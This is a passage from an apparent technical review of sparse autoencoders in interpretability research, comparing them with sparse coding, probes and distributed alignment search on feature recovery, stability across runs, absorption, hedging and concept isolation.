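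The researchers made artificial activations by randomly mixing known concepts, usually with ten active at a time, into fewer dimensions than there were concepts. A classifier then had to tell whether the strength of concept 1 exceeded 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test for new combinations. A classifier that had learned to rely on the concepts that appeared with concept 1 in training would fail this test.

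With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and any worse result was due to the method.

Sparse coding with a learned dictionary did better than a linear probe for up to 500 concepts (1,000 according to the paper's conclusion) and worse for more. Up to 500, its accuracy on new combinations reached 0.92, against 0.83 for the probe. At 10,000, its MCC was about 0.3. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

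More data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, raising the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 increased the MCC of sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and Top-K SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

To test whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was at fault, the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with the per-example search. If the encoder had been the main problem, this should have brought the results close to those with the true dictionary. Instead, MCC mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAE's directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. With 100 concepts, the directions from sparse coding had cosines above 0.9 with the true ones, and the only SAE design to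 match this was Top-K, at 0.93. With 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right directions, with cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35.

Because the SAEs learned the wrong directions, they also activated the wrong features. When ten of 5,000 concepts were active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, and only about one was correct. The Top-K SAE activated the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct.

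This is good evidence that a better encoder cannot make up for a poor dictionary, but it does not rule out the encoder as part of the problem. An appendix to the paper describes consistent gains from the swap, especially on new combinations. An SAE also learns its encoder and dictionary together, so a weak encoder may be one reason the dictionary is poor. Replacing the encoder after training cannot test that.

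Vompa trained SAEs with encoders that refine their answer over several steps. These SAEs recovered known features better than one with a single-step Top-K encoder, but results on real models were mixed. One design raised the explained variance on CLIP from 0.70 to 0.76 but did not improve reconstruction on the language model Qwen3-4B. Another design, which picks features one at a time, more than halved the damage to Qwen3-4B's predictions when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations.

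Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification datasets and dictionaries of 16,384 features. Average accuracy was 95.79% for sparse coding, 94.63% for a Top-K SAE and 95.62% for a probe on the raw activations. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six, but it led the probe by an average of less than 0.2 percentage points. The lead was equally small on Pythia-70M, a smaller model. The test texts resembled the training texts, and no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. Sparse coding's large advantage on new combinations has therefore appeared only in artificial data with a modest number of concepts.

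### Classifying with SAE features

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They might still make a concept easier to find, because a classifier has little left to learn if one feature already tracks the concept. This should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. The alternatives were five methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

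With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the alternatives on some test set by luck. The researchers therefore used only validation data to choose the best method for each task, then recorded its test score. They checked whether including SAE probes among the options raised that score. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

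SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, or flipped up to half of the labels. They did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC was 0.64 and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, which showed that it had tracked the English phrase rather than the concept.

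The choice of baseline may partly explain why some earlier studies found an advantage for SAE features. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value over the whole text, SAE probes beat a last-token probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when both used the last token. That share fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probe could also learn which tokens to use. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a positive study from 2025 compared SAE classifiers only with last-token baselines. They also warn that other differences between the two studies may contribute to the conflicting results.

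Later work mostly agrees with the negative result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on entire datasets held out from training, and measured an AUC of 0.912 for raw activations and 0.838 for SAE features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe logistic regression and asking a language model as both detecting concepts better than SAE features did, across 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The closest to an exception is the small lead of sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B, but the ordinary SAE still came last in that comparison.

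SAE features often work well enough for classification, however. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), probes sorted photographs into 100 classes using either raw features or SAE features from vision models. Accuracy exceeded 90% in every case for BLIP and in 18 of 19 cases for DINOv3, but results were weaker for CLIP. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on raw activations also have limits, performing poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

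### When an unsupervised method is worth using

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. A researcher who already knows what to look for can label examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful when the concept is unknown. For example, someone who wants to know why certain headlines attract more readers cannot train a probe for every possible reason, but can check which of an SAE's thousands of candidate features predict the number of clicks and then work out what those features mean.

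A probe needs new labels for each new question, while a single SAE dictionary can be used for many questions about the same layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned probe for a known property, and an SAE when the researcher needs a detailed set of features for exploring or for comparing many questions. Dictionaries can split a concept and vary between training runs, so that set is not a fixed inventory of the model's concepts.

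Even for discovery, an SAE's advantage over a probe can be convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the punctuation clue in the ChatGPT dataset by looking at SAE features. They later learned that they could have found it by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most. The SAE was quicker because public tools already provided examples and descriptions of its features. An SAE can also split a property into several features, while a probe gives only one direction.

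An SAE feature also helped reveal labelling errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature responded to ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the original label for 25% of them. An ordinary probe could also flag some of the errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 SAE features, and that probe was much more accurate than one on the raw activations. Both probes were trained on the faulty labels, while the SAE learned the feature without any labels.

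## Why sparse features and factors of variation differ

A factor of variation, such as colour, has a value in every example, while a sparse feature is inactive in most examples. A single sparse feature therefore cannot represent colour as a whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can at best have separate features for red, green and blue, with exactly one active at a time.

Numerical factors have a similar problem, because most SAE designs do not allow negative feature strengths. If position runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, such an SAE needs one feature for each side. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs of opposite directions.

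A group of features could still correspond neatly to one factor. But SAE training often favours features that combine several factors.

### Three colours and three shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose its activation for a picture is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and all six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The two factors are then completely separate.

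A dictionary with these six directions reconstructs every activation exactly, using two active features, each with a strength of 1. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, also reconstructs every activation exactly but uses only one active feature. The activation for a red square has length √2, because it is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The "red square" direction has length 1, so its feature needs a strength of √2.

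| Dictionary | Directions | Active features per picture | L1 cost (sum of strengths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per value | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One direction per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the better one under the training objective is the one with the lower sparsity penalty, which is the dictionary of combinations. When factors are usually zero, sparsity can identify their original axes. Here both factors are always active, and mixing them gives a sparser code. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty, but with only one active feature allowed, it would also need the nine combinations to reconstruct perfectly.

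The combination directions overlap. For example, "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share red. This overlap doesn't harm reconstruction, since no object is both a square and a circle. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two features as their cosine times the average product of their strengths, which is zero for these two features.

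The size of the dictionary limits how far this can go. With four factors of ten values each, the options include the following.

| Grouping | Directions | Active features | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate factors | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Two pairs of factors | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Three factors together, one separate | 1,010 | 2 | 2.73 |
| All four together | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

An SAE with 4,096 features has enough directions for the third option but not the fourth. The activations are the same in every row, so the description with the lowest penalty depends on how many directions the researcher allows.

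### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. That feature split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splitting in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B using a task that involved identifying the first letter of a word. In one SAE, one feature responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they gave a probe the most useful feature for a letter, then the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever the extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected,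 and its maximum is 1.) Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

This kind of splitting lowers a completeness score but is fairly harmless, because a researcher who finds both features can add them together, and a separate feature for capitals is sometimes useful.

Feature absorption is more misleading. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with "s". A clear dictionary would activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature for this word. An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the red square. The general feature then fails to activate on "short", an exception that its description doesn't mention.

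Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect in artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four units. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, one unit responded to feature 0 except when feature 1 was present. Another unit responded to feature 1 and added both features' directions to the reconstruction. Because the SAE had a unit available for each feature and each feature was a single sparse direction, neither superposition nor a shortage of units caused the effect.

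They then traced a case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature in an SAE with about 16,000 features detected words starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature specific to that word activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first feature's cosine, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

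Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Removing only the part of the "short" feature that lay outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the general spelling direction, even though the SAE had included that direction in a feature for one particular word.

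Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The evidence comes from spelling tasks, where labels are easy to obtain, but the explanation applies to any hierarchy of concepts.

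A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by training the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. Features for general concepts tend to form in that first part, where they cannot rely on more specific features outside it. In the 2025 SAEBench results, Karvonen and colleagues found that this design did best on absorption, and that its advantage was clearest in dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

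### Correlated concepts in small dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller does not solve the problem, because a small dictionary mixes concepts for a different reason. Suppose concept 1 is active in 25% of examples, and concept 2 is active in a fifth of those examples and in no others. The concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, but the SAE has only one feature.

If the feature's direction is exactly that of concept 1, it reconstructs concept 1 perfectly and misses concept 2 completely. The squared error is 1 in the 5% of examples with both concepts, for an average of 0.050. Now suppose the direction contains 0.24 parts of concept 2 for every part of concept 1. The error for concept 1 alone rises from 0 to 0.05, but the error for both together falls from 1 to 0.55. The average falls to 0.038, so the mixed direction is better. (This calculation assumes that the encoder and decoder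 use the same direction, with no bias or sparsity penalty.)

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on this case and found almost the same mixture, with about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. They call the effect feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it, because adding concept 2 did not make the feature active more often. When the two concepts occurred together less often than chance, the feature instead contained a negative amount of concept 2. An SAE with enough features for both concepts learned them correctly despite their correlation, as long as each sometimes occurred without the other.

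Changing the dictionary size to reduce hedging tends to increase absorption, and vice versa. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller dictionaries, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in larger ones. The early part of a Matryoshka dictionary is in effect a small SAE, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training them, along with unmodified copies for comparison, on the same text. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature should shift along the new one's direction. These shifts were larger than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer features. The measure gives the size of a shift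 but not whether the old feature lost or gained part of the new one. The results are good evidence that features depend on what else the dictionary has room for, but they don't show how much any particular feature is mixed with others.

### No single correct size

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find one correct set of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. They tested for completeness and indivisibility using SAEs of different sizes, mainly eight for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features.

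The first test was to insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already had, so the reconstruction contains the same information twice.

A dictionary of 768 features was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in a larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the smaller one. Features without a counterpart usually reduced the reconstruction error. One responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where this feature was active and by 0.48 on other inputs.

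Most of the other features in the larger dictionary described information that the smaller one already had. Replacing the smaller dictionary's counterparts with these features lowered the average number of active features, as expected from the example of the coloured shapes. Some were close to several features in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations of those features.

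To check for combinations more directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in a 49,152-feature dictionary. In the example of coloured shapes, a meta-SAE could split each of the nine combination directions into the sum of a colour and a shape. In GPT-2, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

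Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the parts carry information about the features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, so many features may contain something specific that their parts leave out. The parts also depend on the size of the meta-SAE, which had 2,304 features, and may not be the smallest units.

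Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several SAE sizes and choose one that suits the task. This is reasonable for a tool, but it means the number of features in an SAE is not an estimate of how many factors a model represents.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

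Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-K SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. The 30% and 42% figures are therefore specific to particular training choices and don't apply to SAEs in general.

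Features found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some found in only one run also had accurate descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses features that a person would recognise.

Separately trained SAEs agree much more closely on their most active features than on their features overall. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2, a version of SigLIP. The average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16. But 512 features accounted for about 99% of the total activation strength, and when they compared only the top 512 from each run, the average rose to 0.92.

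Paulo and Belrose found a similar tendency in Pythia. The most frequently active features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, although some features not shared across runs were active fairly often. An SAE is thus fairly dependable for finding what is common in a model's activations, but least dependable for rare concepts, which are often the reason for training a large dictionary.

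### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

Two studies from 2026 tried to make SAEs produce consistent results. Nelson and colleagues point out that stable directions are not enough, because one dictionary may allow several descriptions of the same activation. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose a dictionary contains a direction for each of the three colours, each of the three shapes and each of the nine combinations. One encoder could represent a red square as "red" plus "square" and another as "red square", and both would reconstruct the activation exactly.

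There is a proof that independently trained SAEs will nearly agree on both the directions and the strengths of features if four conditions hold. The reconstruction error must be low. Features must occur in varied enough combinations, and their strengths must vary continuously. For any two examples, the features active in either one must all have directions close to perpendicular to each other.

The six single-value directions meet this last condition perfectly, while the combinations "red square" and "red circle", which have a cosine of 0.5, are far from meeting it. A penalty based on this condition would therefore favour separate values over combinations. The theorem does not cover this example, because the strengths of the colours and shapes are fixed.

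Nelson and colleagues added three changes to a Top-K SAE, one at a time. They allowed negative strengths, penalised overlap between features likely to be active in similar examples, and gave the encoder five steps to refine its output. The table shows the overlap between two runs, meaning the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either, with reconstruction error in brackets. The artificial data come from 4,096 independent random directions in 768 dimensions.

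| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.11 (0.447) | 0.40 (0.166) | 0.52 (0.217) |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 (0.318) | 0.63 (0.177) | 0.52 (0.235) |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.49 (0.318) | 0.53 (0.179) | 0.59 (0.237) |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 (0.001) | 0.38 (0.148) | 0.36 (0.191) |

The complete method almost solved the artificial problem but gave the least stable results on both real models, even though its reconstructions were the best. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths accounted for all the improvement, and the overlap penalty reversed part of it.

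The other study, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), replaces the encoder with sparse coding, which searches for the active features. This search had done poorly with large dictionaries in tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, so *Beyond SAEs* adds two steps. After the search has chosen the active features, the method recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty. It also penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions.

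On Pythia-160M, plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 features permanently inactive. Recalculating the strengths fixed this but left 3,191 near-duplicate features, which the penalty removed.

The method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings with up to 12,288 concepts. On four small vision and language models, the average cosine between matched directions in different runs was 0.84, and the average correlation between their strengths was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure, so the main improvement is in the strengths. The method takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and the researchers did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

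In the artificial data, methods whose results agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better. This supports using agreement as a check on real models, where the truth is unknown. But the artificial data came from independent sparse directions, as these methods assume. With coloured shapes, an SAE might find the same nine combinations of colour and shape in every run. The penalty used by Choi and colleagues would not discourage this, because it applies only to features that are active together. Their method was also no better overall than ordinary SAEs at predicting known labels from one or five features.

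### Each design assumes a geometry

Different SAE designs can also learn different features from the same activations. Each design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues derive from the region of activation space where a feature can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a Top-K SAE, features compete to be active, and the regions are cones with their tips at the origin. Concepts then have to differ in direction and all require the same number of features.

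The researchers tested the first assumption on clusters of two-dimensional points, where each cluster represented a concept. Some clusters lay near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than about 0.5 on an inseparable one.

Another experiment used five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. A Top-K SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when K was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so a K large enough for the most complex concept would be far too large for the simplest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs instead adjusted the number of active features to each concept. Real models also have concepts that differ in their number of dimensions, such as the weekday circles.

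Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, whose features respond to activations near a learned point rather than along a direction. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster but sometimes split a cluster into smaller ones. On DINOv2, its features were the best match for single classes of photographs, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

All these experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, so every example belonged to one cluster. A geometry that suits such categories may not suit factors like colour and shape, because every object has both. In the earlier example, red squares and red circles are at different points, so a method based on nearby points might well learn the nine combinations of colour and shape instead of the two factors separately.

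### Random networks and formal languages

An SAE can also find features that have little to do with what the model learned. This may be why trained and random networks got similar interpretability scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A network with random weights still preserves information about the current input word, and a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

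Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for the same network with random weights, and the trained model's SAEs scored considerably higher on most measures. The exception was a test that removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe becomes less accurate. The researchers caution that they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs for the same model, and that probes on the random network were less accurate to begin with. A full set of tests is therefore better evidence about training than an easily described feature, which is only weak evidence.

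Formal languages allow a more direct comparison with known factors, because the experimenter writes the grammar. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three such languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences.

In the arithmetic language, a model has to track how many more expressions it needs to finish the sequence. This count is a factor with a value at every step, but the SAE had a feature that was active only when the count was exactly 1. In the bracket language, where the factor is the number of brackets still open, a feature was active only above a certain number. Each feature thus covered only part of its factor's range, as one would expect from features that are usually off. For the English sentences, the SAEs had features for parts of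 speech such as adjectives.

These results depended heavily on the training set-up. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the transformer still produced valid sequences. For English, Top-K SAEs averaged 92% without normalisation and 0.4% when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions. SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged about 1% or less on English in every set-up. These averages include all the dictionary sizes and sparsity settings tested, so well-chosen settings would do better, but researchers studying a real model have no grammar to help them choose.

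The features also failed to control the model's output. The researchers forced the "one more expression" feature to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum while the transformer completed sequences, but in their examples the transformer still produced the correct number of expressions each time. Changing the adjective feature had essentially no visible effect either. The transformer may not use these directions, or other features may carry the same information, and changing one feature at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

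### Whether the finer features belong to the model

A defender of SAEs could reply that the model may use finer units than the factors people name. It may represent a red square as a single feature, in which case it would be a mistake to expect separate features for colour and shape.

Some evidence fits this view. An ordinary SAE for CLIP had one "beer bottle" feature, while Choi and colleagues found several that responded to bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their method produced about 9,000 features that recurred across runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. In Uselis and colleagues' study of vision models, sums of factor vectors explained only about half of the variance examined, so units specific to particular combinations could account for some of the rest.

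But the coloured shapes example shows that an SAE may learn combined features instead of separate ones even when the activation is just the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Finding a "red square" feature, even in every run, is therefore not enough to show that the model represents "red square" as a unit.

A better test applies the averaging method from the vision studies to the activations. If the overall average plus the vectors for "red" and "square" equals the activation for a red square, a combined feature adds nothing beyond "red" and "square" at that layer, although a later layer could still compute the combination. If there is a remainder, researchers can remove only the remainder and check whether the model behaves differently on red squares. A change in behaviour would show that the model uses something specific to the combination.

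Chanin and colleagues tested whether a model uses its feature for the word "short" as a unit when spelling. When they removed the feature but kept its component along the general "starts with S" direction, the model's spelling hardly changed, which suggests that it relied on the general direction instead. That result covers one word and one task. The model might still use "short" as a unit when it predicts what follows the word, which a spelling task would not reveal.

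## Changing one concept without changing others

If removing a feature changes a model's behaviour, the model was using that feature. It is harder to show that one concept can be changed independently, because the other concepts must also stay the same. Some researchers test for this by copying part of an activation from one input to another. Others steer single features and measure everything that changes.

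### Swapping Paris's continent for Tokyo's

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". A researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records its activation at the word "Tokyo". The researcher then copies one part of that activation, thought to hold the continent, into the same place in the Paris run. If the answer becomes "Asia", that part carries the continent. Next, the researcher makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak". If the part carries only the continent, the answer should still be "French". If the answer becomes "Japanese", the part carries the language too.

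Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The copied part always has a value that some real input produced, whereas steering can push an activation far outside its normal range.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a large test from such swaps. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For a given attribute, the cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the other city's answer, as with "Asia". The isolation score is the share of swaps after which questions about the remaining attributes keep their original answers. The overall score is the average of the two:

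Disentangle = ½(Cause + Isolation).

If the model normally answers every question correctly, a swap that has no effect scores about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. A swap that replaces everything about the city ideally scores 1 for cause and about 0 for isolation. In both cases the two scores average about 0.5, so only an average well above 0.5 is evidence of separation.

### Searching for the right subspace

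Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the swap itself to find the part of the activation to copy. It looks for k perpendicular directions of length 1. If these directions form the columns of a matrix U, the swap replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + UUᵀ(h_source − h).

Multiplying a vector by UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace spanned by the k directions, so the new activation matches the source (Tokyo) inside the subspace and the original (Paris) outside it.

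DAS starts from random directions. After each swap, gradient descent adjusts the directions so that the model is more likely to give the answer the swap should have produced. The model's weights stay fixed. Like DAS, a linear probe learns from labels, but it is trained to predict an attribute rather than to change it.

The original DAS objective only rewards swaps for changing the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, which also penalises swaps that change the answers to questions about other attributes.

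If the swap must be a simple projection, it can alter the other factor or change the intended one by the wrong amount, as the mixed code h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c shows. Swapping along (1, −1), the direction used to read position, gives the object the right position but shifts its colour by 1.5 for every unit it moves. Swapping along (2, 1), the direction that changes only position, preserves the colour but puts the position off by 0.6 for every unit of colour difference between the two pictures. A projection can isolate one factor exactly only if the vectors that change the two factors are perpendicular. An SAE does not have this restriction when it uses one vector to detect a feature and another to reconstruct it.

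### Results on city attributes

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, making each swap at the last token of the name. The table shows the overall scores as percentages, averaged over all five kinds of entity.

| Method | How it finds the part to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | No search | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Unlabelled data, then a labelled selection | 39.5 | 39.1 |
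| SAE | Unlabelled data, then a labelled selection | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Results of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | Results of swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Results of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Results of swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods trained on swaps did best, which is unsurprising because the test also uses swaps. Still, multi-task DAS generalised to cities or prompts it had not seen, using a subspace of only about 4% of the activation's dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

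The SAE's score depends on both how well its features separate attributes and how accurately it reconstructs activations. Reconstruction errors can change answers even when the features are right. The other methods only rotate the activation or select from it, so they lose no information.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. When ordinary DAS swapped a city's continent, its time zone changed 62% of the time. The multi-task version mostly prevented this, but no method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods failed on the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. For instance, if Llama2 works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language. The test would count that as a failure of isolation, even though the swap had changed only one variable inside the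 model.

Separation also developed gradually through the network. The country subspace already had a fairly high cause score at layer 8, but its isolation score rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. A method that fails at one layer might therefore succeed at a later one.

### SAE features compared with neurons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, extends these swaps to the steps of a hypothetical algorithm. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might compute that 7 + 5 produces a carry of 1. Adding 30 and 47 produces no carry. If a researcher copies the carry value from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The benchmark counts how often the model's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's.

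The study compared SAE features with neurons by using the same supervised procedure to learn a mask over each, which selected the units to swap. Any difference therefore came from the units themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
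| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Place of the right answer in a multiple-choice list | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

SAE features did worse than neurons in every row. On Gemma-2-2B, they beat neurons by about a percentage point in the best layer for continent and language, but did worse on average. In the city tasks, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%. The SAE's average for country was no better.

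The mask can choose any number of neurons, so its success does not mean that individual neurons represent concepts. A large enough group can hold a concept that no single neuron isolates. DAS usually did better still, which suggests that directions are better units than neurons. But on one set of science questions, the neuron mask moved the answer itself at least as well as DAS in the best layer.

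The carry results were poor for every method, and on Gemma-2-2B they were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models in *MIB* may have no carry variable or may represent it nonlinearly. A failed search does not show which explanation is correct.

SAEs did better in a study of one narrow task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". It compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary built from the concepts known to matter for this task. Top-K SAEs and gated SAEs, another recent design, were competitive with the dictionary at both separating the concepts and controlling the model. A supervised dictionary is useful for comparison because it shows how well the concepts can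 be separated in a particular model. But building one requires knowing the relevant concepts, which is realistic for this well-studied task but rarely for others.

### What a nonlinear map can prove

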